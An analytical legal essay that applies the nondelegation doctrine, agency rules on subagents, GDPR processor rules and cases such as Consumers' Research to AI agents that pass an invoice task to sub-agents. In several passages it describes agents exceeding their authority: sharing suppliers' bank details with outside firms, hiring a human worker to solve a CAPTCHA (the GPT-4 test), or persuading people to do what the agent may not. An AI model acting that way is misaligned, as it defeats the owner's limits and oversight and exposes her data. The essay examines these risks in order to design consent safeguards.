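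A week later, the Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without the causes Congress had required. In response, Gorsuch, writing only for himself, called for a stronger nondelegation doctrine. According to Epstein Becker Green, he argued that Congress might not have given such agencies so much power if it had known the President would control them. Locke worried similarly about power passing from a trusted ruler to his successors. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees that broad delegations make abuse more likely but rejects Gorsuch's solution.

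### Is the user Congress, or is her agent?

In the analogy so far, the invoice owner stands for the people, her agent for Congress and the sub-agent for an agency. But it's also natural to think of the owner's instruction as a statute, which makes her Congress and her agent the agency. This second version leads to different rules, and it fits Gorsuch's language in the tariff case, where he calls Congress the principal and executive officials its agents.

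If the owner takes the place of Congress, the test measures how clear her instruction is. The instruction passes if it states what she wants and where the agent must stop, and within those limits the agent may use its judgment. If the instruction fails, the agent should ask for a better one. This version of the test doesn't settle whether the agent may use a sub-agent, because a clear instruction remains clear whoever carries it out. Much of the constitutional reason for the test also doesn't apply to the owner. Congress holds its power on behalf of other people, who have a right to complain if it gives that power away. The owner is spending her own money and may be as vague as she likes, so for her the test is advice on drafting.

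If the first agent corresponds to Congress, the owner's instruction corresponds to the Constitution, and the message that starts the sub-agent corresponds to a statute. The agent may not give away its whole task, but it may leave some discretion to a sub-agent if its message includes a purpose and limits. In this version, the agent and the company that built it have the duty to be clear. They are handling authority that belongs to somebody else, so the reason for having a nondelegation doctrine still applies.

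Suppose the owner writes a careful instruction, and her agent hands the job to a sub-agent with the message "Deal with these invoices." This passes the test if the owner stands in for Congress, because her instruction was clear, but fails if the agent does, because its message gives the sub-agent no principle to follow.

Suppose the owner writes only "Sort out the suppliers", and her agent tells a sub-agent to compare 40 invoices with the purchase orders, list the differences and contact nobody. The agent's message passes the intelligible-principle test, but the owner's instruction probably doesn't. On Scalia's reasoning in *Whitman*, the agent's caution can't make up for the missing limits in her instruction, because the agent chose its limits itself. That seems too severe for a private errand, and most owners would be pleased with such an agent. But the agent could also drop those limits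 without breaking any instruction from the owner.

The version of the analogy that treats the agent as Congress is more useful for sub-delegation, but it assumes that the agent may delegate. Courts accept that Congress may use agencies and ask only how much guidance it gave them. But the invoice owner never agreed to any sub-agents, and clear messages between agents don't replace her consent.

### Three instructions for the invoice agent

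The owner could have written her instruction in several ways:

1. "Do whatever is best about our suppliers."
2. "Check this month's 40 supplier invoices and prepare the payments needed to settle the correct ones."
3. "Check these 40 invoices against our purchase orders. Prepare payments for the ones that match, up to $20,000 in total, and send nothing until I approve it. If you can't confirm a supplier's bank details, leave that invoice out and tell me."

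If we treat the owner as Congress, her first instruction resembles the law in *Schechter*. It gives the agent an aim but doesn't limit how to pursue it, so the agent could pay the suppliers, bargain with them or replace them. A judge might still uphold the instruction because of its context, for example if the owner had attached the invoices and asked for the same check every month. Without context like that, the instruction should fail the test.

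The second instruction passes, though it states no limit on the amount. The words "needed to settle" work like "sufficient" in the FCC's statute. If the correct invoices come to $14,000, the agent should prepare payments for exactly $14,000. "Prepare" is also a boundary, though weaker than an explicit ban on sending money.

The third instruction easily passes. The Court's test would not require its $20,000 cap, but the cap is useful here. If the FCC collects too much in one quarter, its rules require a correction in the next. An owner who pays a forged invoice may never recover the money, so the cap limits her loss if the agent misjudges which invoices are correct. A cap alone would be a poor instruction, however, because "Spend up to $20,000 on suppliers" is a smaller version of Kagan's $5 trillion law.

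None of these instructions mentions other agents. The third comes closest to ruling out the outside firm, because it requires the agent to leave out an invoice whose bank details it can't confirm. But an agent could reason that paying a verification firm is one way to confirm them.

If the agent is treated as Congress instead, the messages between agents have to pass the test. The first might be "Check these 40 invoices against the purchase orders and report any problems", and the next "Tell me whether these bank details are genuine." Each gives a purpose and a limit, so each would probably pass, even though the suppliers' bank details would end up with a firm the owner has never heard of.

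### A test that almost every instruction passes

Only two statutes have ever failed the courts' test, and a developer who copied it for AI agents could expect it to block few delegations. Most users state a goal, and the surrounding files and conversation usually supply some limits. The test might restrain agents even less than it restrains Congress. Hundreds of legislators have to agree on the wording of a statute, and they sometimes leave it vague because they can't agree. A language model can quickly write a purpose and a list of limits, even for a job the sub-agent shouldn't be given.

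The courts' reasons for leniency mostly don't apply to software. Judges hesitate to overrule an elected legislature, and they try to interpret a statute in a way that upholds it. They also know that striking down a law can disrupt programs that millions of people depend on. When an agent stops before a doubtful handoff, the result is usually a delay and a question to the user. Developers could therefore require the two things judges look for, a policy and boundaries, and apply a much stricter standard to both.

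They could also borrow the rule that larger powers need more guidance, which the majority, Kavanaugh and Gorsuch all accepted in *Consumers' Research*. According to *Notice & Comment*, if the Court tightens the test, it will probably do so by enforcing this rule. For the invoices, one sentence of guidance would be enough for a sub-agent that only reads and compares documents. A sub-agent that can prepare payments should also receive the list of payees, the ceiling and the ban on sending anything before approval.

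The strict reading that Gorsuch describes would restrain agents more. The mine manager's emergency did not give him power to borrow, and by the same reasoning an agent that gets stuck while working with a bank account does not gain power to share the account details with a stranger. Gorsuch notes that a private principal can withdraw an agent's authority more easily than Congress can take back a power from the President. Strictness still matters, because withdrawal stops only future acts and the stranger would already have the details.

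Someone still has to decide which powers are unusual enough to need express permission. The nine justices wrote seven opinions in the tariff case and disagreed about whether a special rule for major powers was needed. An AI agent would have to make a similar judgment about its own authority, alone and in the middle of a job. It would be safer for the developer or the owner to list these powers in advance, such as sending money, disclosing bank details and hiring outsiders, and to require the agent to ask before using any that it has not been expressly given.

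## When the law of agency lets an agent appoint a subagent

The ordinary law of agency also restricts when an agent may hand work to someone else. In *Catlin v. Bell*, an English case of 1815, a woman gave a ship's master some hats to sell for her in the West Indies, according to an article from the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. He said he couldn't sell them there, so he passed them to someone else to sell in Caracas. An earthquake destroyed the hats, and he had nothing to pay her. The court ruled against him because she had placed "a special confidence" in him, so he had no right to hand the goods to another person or send them somewhere new.

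The master may have been trying to get her a better price, and there is no sign that the seller in Caracas was careless or dishonest. The master was liable simply for delegating the sale without permission. An agent who does this takes on risks that would otherwise fall on the principal, including earthquakes.

### The reason behind the maxim

Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who wrote a treatise on agency, explained why a delegate cannot delegate. A principal trusts an agent personally, so the agent cannot give the job to a stranger whose "ability and integrity" the principal may not know. Story added that the principal might know the stranger and still not choose him. Appointing even a competent and honest substitute therefore takes the choice away from the principal.

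Chest of Books' *The Rights And Obligations Of Principal And Agent As To Each Other*, a chapter from an old legal treatise, adds that if agents could appoint one substitute simply because they were agents, they could appoint another for the same reason, and the principal's original choice would matter very little.

Story's reason for the rule also limits it. A later treatise by Floyd Mechem applied the rule to powers that a principal gives because of an agent's personal qualities, or that call for the agent's own knowledge and judgment. If the principal never cared who did the work, appointing a subagent betrays no personal trust. The rule is therefore a presumption with exceptions.

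### Consent, custom, ministerial acts and emergencies

An agent may appoint a subagent if the principal expressly agrees. The invoice owner could write, "You may use other agents to check bank details." But permission to appoint a helper isn't obviously permission for the helper to appoint its own. Under Canon 137 of the Catholic Church's 1983 code, nobody may pass on a subdelegated power again unless the person who delegated it expressly granted this. By that rule, the owner's sentence would let her agent start sub-agents, but those sub-agents couldn't start their own, whereas Claude Code allows five levels of sub-agents.

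Custom can authorize an agent to appoint a subagent without express permission. India's Contract Act of 1872 lets an agent use a subagent for work he agreed to do himself if the custom of the trade or the nature of the agency allows it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Thomas Wilson and Company v. Horace Smith*, a dispute about a bill that a subagent had collected, counsel argued that the law also implies authority to delegate when the job can't lawfully be done any other way, and gave the example of a licensed auctioneer.

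Custom is a fair substitute for consent only if the principal can be expected to know it. Programmers who use coding agents see them start sub-agents all the time, so they can hardly claim not to know the custom. The invoice owner may not know this happens. Even if she did, a custom of splitting up work inside one product wouldn't cover hiring another company.

An agent may also delegate a ministerial act, meaning one that needs no significant judgment. The Federalist Society article mentions insurance agents who appointed clerks to sign policies. Signing was probably ministerial if somebody else had already decided to issue the policies. Copying the totals from 40 invoices into a table is also ministerial, but deciding whether a supplier's new bank account looks suspicious takes significant judgment.

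The exception for mechanical acts suits software imperfectly because it depends on how much judgment an act needs and ignores how much harm the act can do. Sending a payment and forwarding a file of bank details take no judgment, but the owner has most reason to worry about acts like these. The owner also may not know the subagent, whereas a merchant knew the clerk who carried cash to the bank. An AI agent should pass on a job without asking the owner only if the job is both mechanical and unlikely to do harm.

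Emergencies are the last exception. Kolt quotes the official comments on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of American agency law. The comments allow an agent to appoint a subagent in emergencies and other unforeseen circumstances if it isn't feasible to reach the principal and the agent has to act to protect the principal's interests. Doubtful bank details don't meet that standard, because the agent can leave the invoice unpaid and ask the owner. Suppose instead that the owner has approved a payment and boarded a plane, and her agent then discovers that the account is fraudulent. If its request to cancel fails and only the bank's own agent can hold the money, her agent should ask the bank's agent for help.

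The mine manager in the 1841 case could not borrow money even in an emergency. That seems to conflict with the rule that an emergency can let an agent appoint a subagent, but the two are compatible if an emergency only lets an agent delegate powers it already has. The invoice agent could then get help to cancel a payment it had prepared, but it couldn't take out a loan to cover the loss.

A sub-agent that has no tool for asking the user a question, as in Claude Code, can still reach the principal, because the agent that started it can pass the question on. The missing tool therefore does not create an emergency by itself.

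### Section 3.15 of the Restatement

Section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to perform functions that the agent agreed to perform for the principal. An agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to make the appointment. It has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did.

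An agent can bind its principal through apparent authority even when it lacks actual authority. Suppose the owner lets her agent write from her business email address, and the agent uses it to order a service she never wanted from the verification firm. If the firm reasonably assumes that she approved the order, she may owe it a fee. Her agent has still done wrong, because section 8.09 obliges an agent to stay within its actual authority.

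In agency law, a subagent is an agent of both the agent that appointed it and that agent's principal, and it owes loyalty to both. For example, it may not use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes, even if the principal has never heard of the subagent. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

Outsiders may be in a different position. Under *Ca. Civ. Code § 2351*, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal just as the original agent does, so an owner who consents to subagents lets more people act in her name. The original agent is not responsible to third persons for the subagent's acts. If a checker wrongly told a supplier's bank that the supplier was a fraud, the supplier couldn't hold the agent that appointed the checker responsible, but might have a claim against the owner.

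It isn't clear that the verification firm would be a subagent. According to the Restatement's comments, which Kolt quotes, it can be hard to tell a subagent from someone who merely provides a service. The firm looks more like a service provider, since it presumably sells the same check to anyone and decides how to carry it out. In that case it owes the owner no duty of loyalty under section 3.15, although it has the same bank details. Whether the firm is a subagent matters less to her than whether her agent had authority to reveal those details.

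### Kolt's doubts about AI agents

The Restatement's definition of "person" does not include software, so section 3.15 can serve only as a model for AI agents. Kolt thinks developers or lawmakers might be able to adapt it, but he finds several difficulties.

One problem is that an agent's authority to appoint a subagent usually depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Kolt notes that determining what an AI agent believes is both hard and controversial. This problem looks manageable. He cites an argument by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin that objective standards can support liability for AI agents that have no intentions. A developer could similarly ignore the agent's beliefs and require it to identify the words in the owner's instruction that permit the handoff, or to ask the owner if it can't find any.

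Conflicts of interest are harder to resolve. Kolt asks what a sub-agent should do when the agent that started it and the human at the top have conflicting interests, since the human may know much less about the sub-agent than the agent does. Section 3.15 makes the subagent an agent of both but doesn't rank them. For example, the invoice agent might tell its checker to ignore small mismatches so the job finishes sooner. The owner would want to know, but the checker reports to the agent that gave the order. The checker's duty to the owner does little to protect her unless it also has a way to reach her.

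Kolt also mentions the risk that sub-agents will collude. He quotes Chan and colleagues, who warn that each sub-agent may malfunction or come under attack, and that stopping an agent may require stopping its sub-agents too. Human agents can also appoint many helpers, but having to find and pay each one slows them down.

To deal with ambiguous authority in general, Kolt suggests training agents to be "humble", meaning uncertain about what their principals want. Such agents would ask more questions, which he acknowledges would take up the principal's time and make delegating less valuable. This is a reason to look for forms of consent that don't require a new question at each handoff.

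### Lawson's argument and the power of attorney

Lawson thinks the nondelegation doctrine is the agency rule applied to Congress. *I'm Leavin' It (All) Up to You* describes the Constitution as a kind of agency document by which "We the People" entrust some of their affairs to particular institutions. A principal can generally delegate whatever it could do itself, so a legislature with its own power could give that power to anyone. Lawson sees Congress as only an agent, so he calls its delegation of power "subdelegation" and thinks Congress needs permission to do it.

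Lawson then finds no exception that would let Congress subdelegate. The Constitution doesn't expressly permit it. It lets Congress make laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's powers, but Lawson thinks a law giving other officials the substance of the lawmaking power cannot be proper. He also rejects an exception for custom, because a government with powers separated in the American way was new and no custom could have grown up around it.

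The Federalist Society article, which otherwise largely follows Lawson, calls the exception for ministerial acts a "much more formidable objection." It answers the objection by treating every act as ministerial unless it coercively binds citizens. This answer is weak because, in private law, whether an act is ministerial depends on how much judgment it requires, and rules that bind no citizen, such as those for running the armed forces, can require a great deal.

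Lawson and Guy Seidman argue in a book that the Constitution is, or closely resembles, a power of attorney, a document authorizing one person to act for another. Mikhail (2019), in *Is the Constitution a Power of Attorney or a Corporate Charter?*, rejects this comparison and disputes their claim that the Constitution is not a corporate charter. The choice could matter because a charter sets up a lasting institution, and a company's directors aren't expected to do all its work in person. Sherry (2019) reports that Lawson and Seidman concede that the arguments for a charter are "powerful". They reply that a corporation with delegated power would also have fiduciary duties, the duties of someone entrusted with another's affairs. Lawson adds that eighteenth-century law applied the same rule against subdelegation to every document of this kind.

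That reply works only if the Constitution is a fiduciary instrument. In *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, Bray and Miller (2020) argue that scholars who read it this way take Locke too literally and make mistakes about how to identify a fiduciary relationship. The dispute matters because, according to Primus's (2019) summary in *The Elephant Problem*, the book's reading would make the Affordable Care Act unconstitutional, among other results that modern libertarians would welcome.

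The invoice owner can apply the private rule without settling what the Constitution is, because her instruction does authorize someone to act for her. The rule therefore applies to her case more directly than the constitutional doctrine built on it. Lawson's argument about custom is also stronger for AI agents than for Congress, because Congress has given officials wide discretion for more than two centuries, while business owners have had only a few years to learn how AI agents divide their work.

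### What counts as consent

The owner can give specific consent, for example by agreeing that a particular firm may check the bank details on these invoices. She can also give general consent by agreeing in advance to a type of helper. Her agent then tells her before it adds a new one, so that she can object.

Consent can also be implied. According to Singapore Law Watch, a legal information site, implied authority arises when conduct and circumstances make the principal's consent clear without express words. Suppose the owner read in last month's report that a sub-agent had compared her invoices with the purchase orders, and she replied, "Good, do the same this month." She has implicitly agreed to that use of a sub-agent. If the report hadn't mentioned the sub-agent, the same reply wouldn't show whether she agreed to the use of one.

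Silence differs from implied consent because it gives no evidence of whether the principal agreed. This matters for products that start sub-agents by default. The American Law Institute traces an agent's actual authority to what the principal communicated to the agent. When a developer turns on a setting that the owner has never seen, the communication comes from the developer, not the owner. The owner's continued use of the product is better evidence of consent if she knew about the setting and how to turn it off.

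Section 8.06 of the Restatement sets conditions for a principal's consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The agent must act in good faith and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. The same conditions would suit consent to subagents. A line in the terms of service that the product "may use third-party services" wouldn't meet them, because she couldn't learn from it that a stranger will see her suppliers' bank details.

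Consent can also expire without anyone withdrawing it. Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the verification firm announces that thieves have copied its customer records, the principal's earlier approval no longer covers sending the firm more records.

### The European rule for data processors

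Article 28 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows how specific and general consent can work in practice. Under the GDPR, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles it on the controller's behalf. If the invoice owner's business fell under the GDPR, the bank details of suppliers who are sole traders would count as personal data. She would be the controller, and the company running her AI agent would normally be her processor.

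Under Article 28, a processor may not engage another processor without the controller's prior written authorization, which can be specific or general. If the authorization is general, the processor must tell the controller about any planned addition or replacement and give it a chance to object. The processor must also bind the new processor by contract to the same data protection obligations, and it remains fully liable to the controller if the new processor fails to meet them. Section 3.15 has a similar rule on responsibility, but Article 28 also requires each processor to pass on its obligations. The message that starts an AI sub-agent can easily omit such obligations.

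A controller's silence has different effects under the two forms of authorization. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, says in its *Guidelines 07/2020* that a request for specific authorization counts as refused if the controller doesn't answer by the deadline. Under a general authorization, failing to object in time can count as agreement. This is reasonable because the controller has already accepted the procedure and been told of the change. In a 2024 opinion, the Board added that controllers should have the identity of every processor in the chain readily available.

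Companies typically comply by publishing a list of their sub-processors and giving customers a few weeks' notice of changes. An AI agent that picks a helper mid-task can't wait that long, but it could choose freely from a list the owner has already seen and ask her before using anyone else. Article 28 requires consent for each processor, not each piece of work, so approving the verification firm once could cover all 40 invoices.

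The rule covers only personal data, so it could protect a sole trader's bank details but generally not a large company's. Many customers probably never read the notices, and a small business that objects may have no remedy except to change suppliers. Still, the rule gives some protection to suppliers, whom Locke's argument leaves out.

### Four possible delegates for the invoices

Story's reason depends on one person having ability, integrity and knowledge of the principal's wishes, but an AI agent can have some of these without the others. Suppose the owner has said nothing about sub-agents, and her agent is considering whether to hand the checking to a fresh copy of the same model, a cheaper model from the same company, another company's agent or a human contractor.

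A fresh copy of the agent the owner chose is as able and as honest as the original. The ship's master couldn't have sent a duplicate of himself to Caracas, so the hat case tells us little about delegating to a copy. But the copy may not know what the owner told the first agent. If the message that starts it omits her ban on sending money, it won't know about the limit she cared about most. Her reasons for trusting the first agent apply to the copy if it also receives her limits. They would not apply in the same way to a modified copy. Kolt quotes Chan and colleagues as saying that an agent could fine-tune or train another agent, and the result might behave quite differently from the one she chose.

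If the agent delegates to a cheaper model from the same company, she still has the company she chose, and presumably the same promises about her records. Under Article 28, neither this model nor the fresh copy would count as a new processor, because the company hasn't changed. But she may have paid for the better model because her invoices need careful judgment. She trusts the cheaper one to copy totals, which is ministerial, but not to decide whether a change of bank details is a fraud, at least until tests show that it is good enough.

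But she might have chosen a product and left the choice of model to the company that makes it. If the company told her that it switches between models, she has given something like general consent. Even then, an agent has to act for the principal's benefit, and it is hard to reconcile that duty with the company switching models to save itself money when the switch gives her a worse check.

Another company's agent is a stranger in Story's sense. It may be better at verifying bank details than anything the owner has, just as the seller in Caracas may have been better at selling hats. But she doesn't know who runs it or what they will do with the data. She might also have reasons for refusing that her own agent can't see, such as a past dispute with the firm. Her trust in her own agent doesn't extend to this one, so she needs to have approved it by name, or to have received notice and a fair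 chance to object.

Of the four, only a human contractor fits section 3.15 without adaptation. A contractor can owe the owner duties and has money and a reputation to lose. The owner can sue the contractor, but she didn't choose them, and her trust doesn't extend to them either. She may also mind a stranger reading her accounts more than she minds software doing it.

Hiring people can also let an agent get around its limits. Kolt points to a test in which researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to recruit a human crowd worker to complete a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that tells humans from bots. He also cites a warning that an agent allowed to send email could persuade someone to do what the agent may not. The owner's ban on sending money would have little effect if her agent could hire a bookkeeper to send it. Even an honest bookkeeper asked to "Please settle these invoices" would have no way of knowing that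 the owner had reserved that decision for herself.

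## When a government agency hands its power to another body

The invoice chain has two handoffs, but Congress giving power to an agency is only one. An agency that receives power from Congress and then passes part of it on is a closer match. Courts treat this second handoff differently depending on who receives the power and who makes the final decision.

### Subordinates and outsiders

The leading decision is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). A 1996 law required established local phone companies to rent parts of their networks to new competitors. The FCC had to choose which parts, considering whether a competitor's service would suffer without them. In 2003 it found that competitors throughout the country needed access to the switches that route calls for homes and small businesses, because if a competitor used its own switch,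 a technician had to rewire each new customer's line by hand.

The cost of this rewiring varied from place to place, and the same court had already faulted the FCC for ignoring such differences. So the FCC let state regulators make exceptions and gave them almost unlimited discretion to define a local market. A company that objected to a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but had no assurance that the FCC would answer.

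The court struck down this arrangement in an opinion by Judge Stephen Williams. When Congress gives a power to a federal agency, courts presume that the agency may pass it to a subordinate unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. But to pass it to an outsider, even a state government, the agency needs affirmative evidence that Congress authorized the transfer. The FCC argued that the statute's silence left it free to choose whether to transfer the power. Williams answered that an agency does not gain such authority just because Congress didn't write "Thou Shalt Not" into the statute.

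He had two reasons for treating outsiders differently. If a subordinate makes a bad decision, the agency is clearly responsible, but if an outsider makes it, the public may not know whom to blame. An outsider may also pursue different goals from those of the agency and the statute, a risk he called "policy drift".

Stephenson (2021), a former clerk of Williams, points out in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* that Williams gave no weight to expertise, although the FCC had defended its plan mainly by arguing that state regulators knew their local markets better. Stephenson thinks the court's rule may produce less accurate decisions, but that this may be worth accepting to stop agencies from outsourcing the hard ones.

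In the invoice chain, a sub-agent that checks invoices inside the owner's software resembles a subordinate, while the verification firm's agent is an outsider. By Williams's reasoning, knowing more about bank fraud would not entitle the firm to decide which invoices are safe to pay.

The presumption that officials may delegate to their subordinates is more permissive than the law of agency, under which an agent generally needs permission to appoint anyone. This makes sense because Congress gives powers to departments with thousands of employees and cannot expect the head of one to do everything personally. The woman with the hats, by contrast, dealt with a single ship's master. The presumption suits an owner who knows that her product consists of a main agent and its helpers, since she has hired something like a department, much better than it suits an owner who thinks she is dealing with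 one assistant.

### What an outsider may still do

Williams allowed outsiders to contribute to an agency's decision in three ways. An agency can make another body's approval a condition of its own, as when the managers of a federal seashore gave driving permits only to people who already had one from the neighboring town. It can also use outsiders to collect facts. One federal agency hired a contractor to survey residential treatment centers and then decided for itself which to certify. Finally, outsiders can give advice, but the agency must make the final decision itself and can't "rubber-stamp" their recommendations while vaguely claiming to have the last word.

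Stephenson suggests that the FCC's plan might have survived if the state regulators had sent the FCC reports and recommendations. Even if the FCC had accepted nearly all of them, it would still have made a decision in each case that companies could have challenged.

It is hard to say when advice or fact-finding becomes the decision itself. In a 1977 case, a federal board certified actuaries for pension work if they passed either the board's own exam or one set by a private actuarial society. The court upheld this, and Williams later explained the private exam as partly a condition and partly a fact about the candidate. Stephenson finds the case awkward because the society seems to have decided who qualified, and the board did not directly review its exams. He also mentions *Batterton v. Francis*, in which the Supreme Court allowed a federal department to let states decide whether fathers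 out of work because of a labor dispute counted as unemployed. Differences in the statutes' wording may explain these results, but if so, Williams's categories give agencies less guidance than they appear to.

The invoice agent is finding facts when it asks the verification firm whether an account belongs to a named supplier, but it hands over a decision when it asks whether to pay the supplier. If the agent automatically leaves out every invoice the firm marks as doubtful, the firm's answer also determines the outcome, much as the private exam did. This still seems acceptable if the agent chose that condition for a good reason and can override it.

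Williams's categories don't address confidentiality. They allow an agency to use outsiders for fact-finding, but in the owner's case that would give a stranger the suppliers' bank details. A court reviewing an agency's decision mainly needs to know who made it, while the owner also needs to know who saw her records.

### The President's written permission

Congress can remove the uncertainty by authorizing sub-delegation in advance. Section 301 of title 3 of the US Code lets the President assign a function the law gives him to the head of an executive department or agency, or to another official there whose appointment needs the Senate's consent. That official can then act without the President's approval for each decision. The President must make the assignment in writing and publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. He may attach conditions and can revoke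 the assignment at any time, and he remains responsible for what the official does. Section 302 excludes functions that another law forbids him to delegate.

The invoice owner could copy most of this in a few lines that name the kinds of agents that may compare documents, require a record of each handoff, and keep her right to cancel the permission. If she also published the permission, a bank that gets a request from an unfamiliar agent could check whether she had authorized that agent to make it.

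Section 301 also limits who can receive the President's functions, and the Senate has already examined most of the people who qualify. Nobody has examined the agents that the owner's software might find online. Her permission would therefore need to include a list of approved agents or a standard for choosing them, and it should also specify whether a sub-agent may delegate further.

### Tracing each power to Congress

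Courts usually read the Constitution's grant of "all legislative Powers" to Congress as a ban on delegating those powers. Merrill (2004), in *Rethinking Article I, Section I*, prefers a rule he calls exclusive delegation, under which only Congress may delegate legislative power. Congress could then give an agency wide discretion, but the agency could make binding rules only if Congress had given it that power. Merrill argues on practical grounds that Congress is better at choosing which institution should settle a question than at settling it.

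Adler (2024), in *The Delegation Doctrine*, finds a similar principle in recent Supreme Court cases. He quotes Merrill's view that officials who act with the force of law "must trace any such authority to some provision of enacted law". In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions because of the pandemic, relying on a general public health statute. Congress had expressly authorized an earlier ban but refused to extend it. The agency imposed a new one anyway, and in 2021 the Supreme Court found that it lacked the authority. Adler stresses that an agency's having one power is not evidence that it has a related one, and he treats the major questions doctrine as part of the same principle.

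For AI agents, Merrill's rule would mean checking each power against the owner's words, however many agents have repeated the order. Suppose the invoice agent tells its checker, "Confirm these bank details with an outside service." This order has a clear purpose, so it would probably pass the intelligible-principle test. But it fails Merrill's rule because the owner never authorized her agent to involve an outside service, and the agent cannot create that authority by giving an order.

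His practical argument also applies to AI agents. The owner may not know how to recognize a forged invoice, but she can decide who may see her bank records. However, Congress has committees and staff to help it compare institutions, while she would struggle to compare five verification agents she has never used. She may prefer to approve the companies behind them.

A weakness of exclusive delegation is that it doesn't limit how much power the owner gives away. If she writes "Use any agents you like for anything", every handoff traces back to her. Merrill accepts this for Congress, which is one reason his rule would disrupt government less than a strict ban on delegation. Whether a handoff traces back to the owner also depends on how her instruction is interpreted. Adler allows for incidental powers that courts can reasonably infer from a grant, and an agent could argue that an instruction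 to check invoices includes paying someone else to check them. A version of the major questions doctrine would help, since sharing bank details is a bigger step than comparing totals.

### Private companies with public power

Courts apply a separate rule when the recipient is private. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes it as a ban on giving private actors unsupervised governmental authority. Two cases about coal define the rule.

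The statute in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with miners and bound the other producers in the district to the results. The Supreme Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private businesses whose interests could conflict with those of the competitors they regulated. Congress amended the law so that boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the revised law because the boards worked under the commission's authority and supervision.

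The producers in both cases had the same conflict of interest and probably understood coal prices equally well. The difference was that a disinterested public body could reject what they wanted in the later case.

A conflict of interest can also arise when an agent checks invoices. If the invoice agent asks a supplier's own agent whether the supplier's new bank account is genuine, the answer comes from the party that wants the money. A verification firm that charges for each check has a weaker conflict, because it profits from finding reasons to check again. Both can still provide useful information, but the owner's agent should decide what to do with it and seek confirmation from someone with nothing to gain.

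Not everyone accepts the private nondelegation doctrine as a separate rule. In the Supreme Court's *Consumers' Research* decision, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that nothing in the Constitution's text appears to support a complete ban on private delegation, and cited scholarship that finds little support in history either. Her objection matters less for AI agents because a user's reason to worry about conflicts of interest doesn't depend on the Constitution.

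### The phone fund's administrator

*Consumers' Research* also tested the private nondelegation doctrine, because the FCC uses a private nonprofit corporation, known as the Administrator, to run its phone and internet subsidies. The FCC appoints the Administrator's board and approves its budget. The Administrator may not make policy and must ask the FCC for guidance when a rule is unclear. Anyone who objects to one of the Administrator's actions can have the FCC review it afresh.

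The percentage that carriers pay each quarter, called the contribution factor, comes from two projections:

contribution factor = projected expenses ÷ projected carrier revenue

For example, if the programs are expected to cost $2 billion and the carriers to earn $8 billion, the factor is 25%. The Administrator supplies both projections. It projects revenue by adding up the carriers' own forecasts. Projecting expenses takes more work, but the FCC's rules already determine who qualifies for subsidies, how to calculate them, and, for some programs, how much the fund may spend.

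The Administrator sends the FCC its expense projections at least 60 days before the quarter begins and its revenue projections at least 30 days before, along with supporting documents. The FCC reviews the figures and can revise them. It then calculates and publishes the contribution factor. It can make changes for 14 days after publication, and then the factor is "deemed approved" under its regulations.

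Consumers' Research argued that this last rule let a private company's numbers take effect without formal government approval. Justice Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court (2025), thought this argument ignored everything the FCC does before the 14 days begin. By then the FCC has reviewed the projections, used them to set the factor and published the result, so the end of the 14 days only closes its last opportunity to change its mind.

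The challengers also said the FCC approved the projections almost automatically. Kagan replied that the Administrator's recommendations could not take effect without the FCC's "say-so, regardless of how freely given". She added that a low rejection rate is hard to interpret. The FCC might be paying no attention, but former commissioners said the Administrator shares its figures informally beforehand, so the two could settle disagreements in private. There may also be little to disagree about, since the FCC's rules define the Administrator's task narrowly.

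Kagan's point about the 14 days is convincing. Her answer on automatic approval is less so, because it would protect an official who signs every page unread. The D.C. Circuit's warning against rubber-stamping seems stricter, but that court was deciding whether Congress had authorized the FCC to transfer its decision, while Kagan was deciding whether the FCC had violated the Constitution by giving governmental power to a private company.

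The three dissenters never answered Kagan's question. Justice Gorsuch thought Congress had given the FCC too much power, and for him that was enough to decide the case. He noted that most of the Administrator's directors represent carriers or groups that benefit from the subsidies, and that carriers may pass the cost on to their customers. He also noted that Congress hadn't expressly authorized the FCC to use the company, but that the challengers hadn't made a statutory argument about this. So the Court never decided whether the arrangement would pass a test like Williams's.

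### Can two lawful delegations be unlawful together?

The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had struck down the phone fund. Judge Andrew Oldham (2024), writing for nine of its sixteen judges, strongly suspected that Congress had given the FCC too much power and that the FCC had given the Administrator too much. He declined to rule that either step was unlawful by itself, but held that the combination violated the Constitution because such a "double-layered delegation" had no precedent and left the public unable to hold anyone accountable. The Supreme Court took the case after two other appeals courts had rejected essentially identical challenges.

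Oldham relied on *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). In that case, the President could remove certain officials only for good cause, and those officials faced the same limit on removing members of an accounting board. The Supreme Court assumed that each limit was lawful alone but held that together they left the President with too little control over the board.

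Kagan answered that both restrictions in that case weakened the President's power to remove officials, so each made the other worse. The phone fund raised separate questions about whether the FCC was making laws and whether a private company was governing. She wrote that these "do not operate on the same axis", so two arguments that fail separately cannot succeed when combined.

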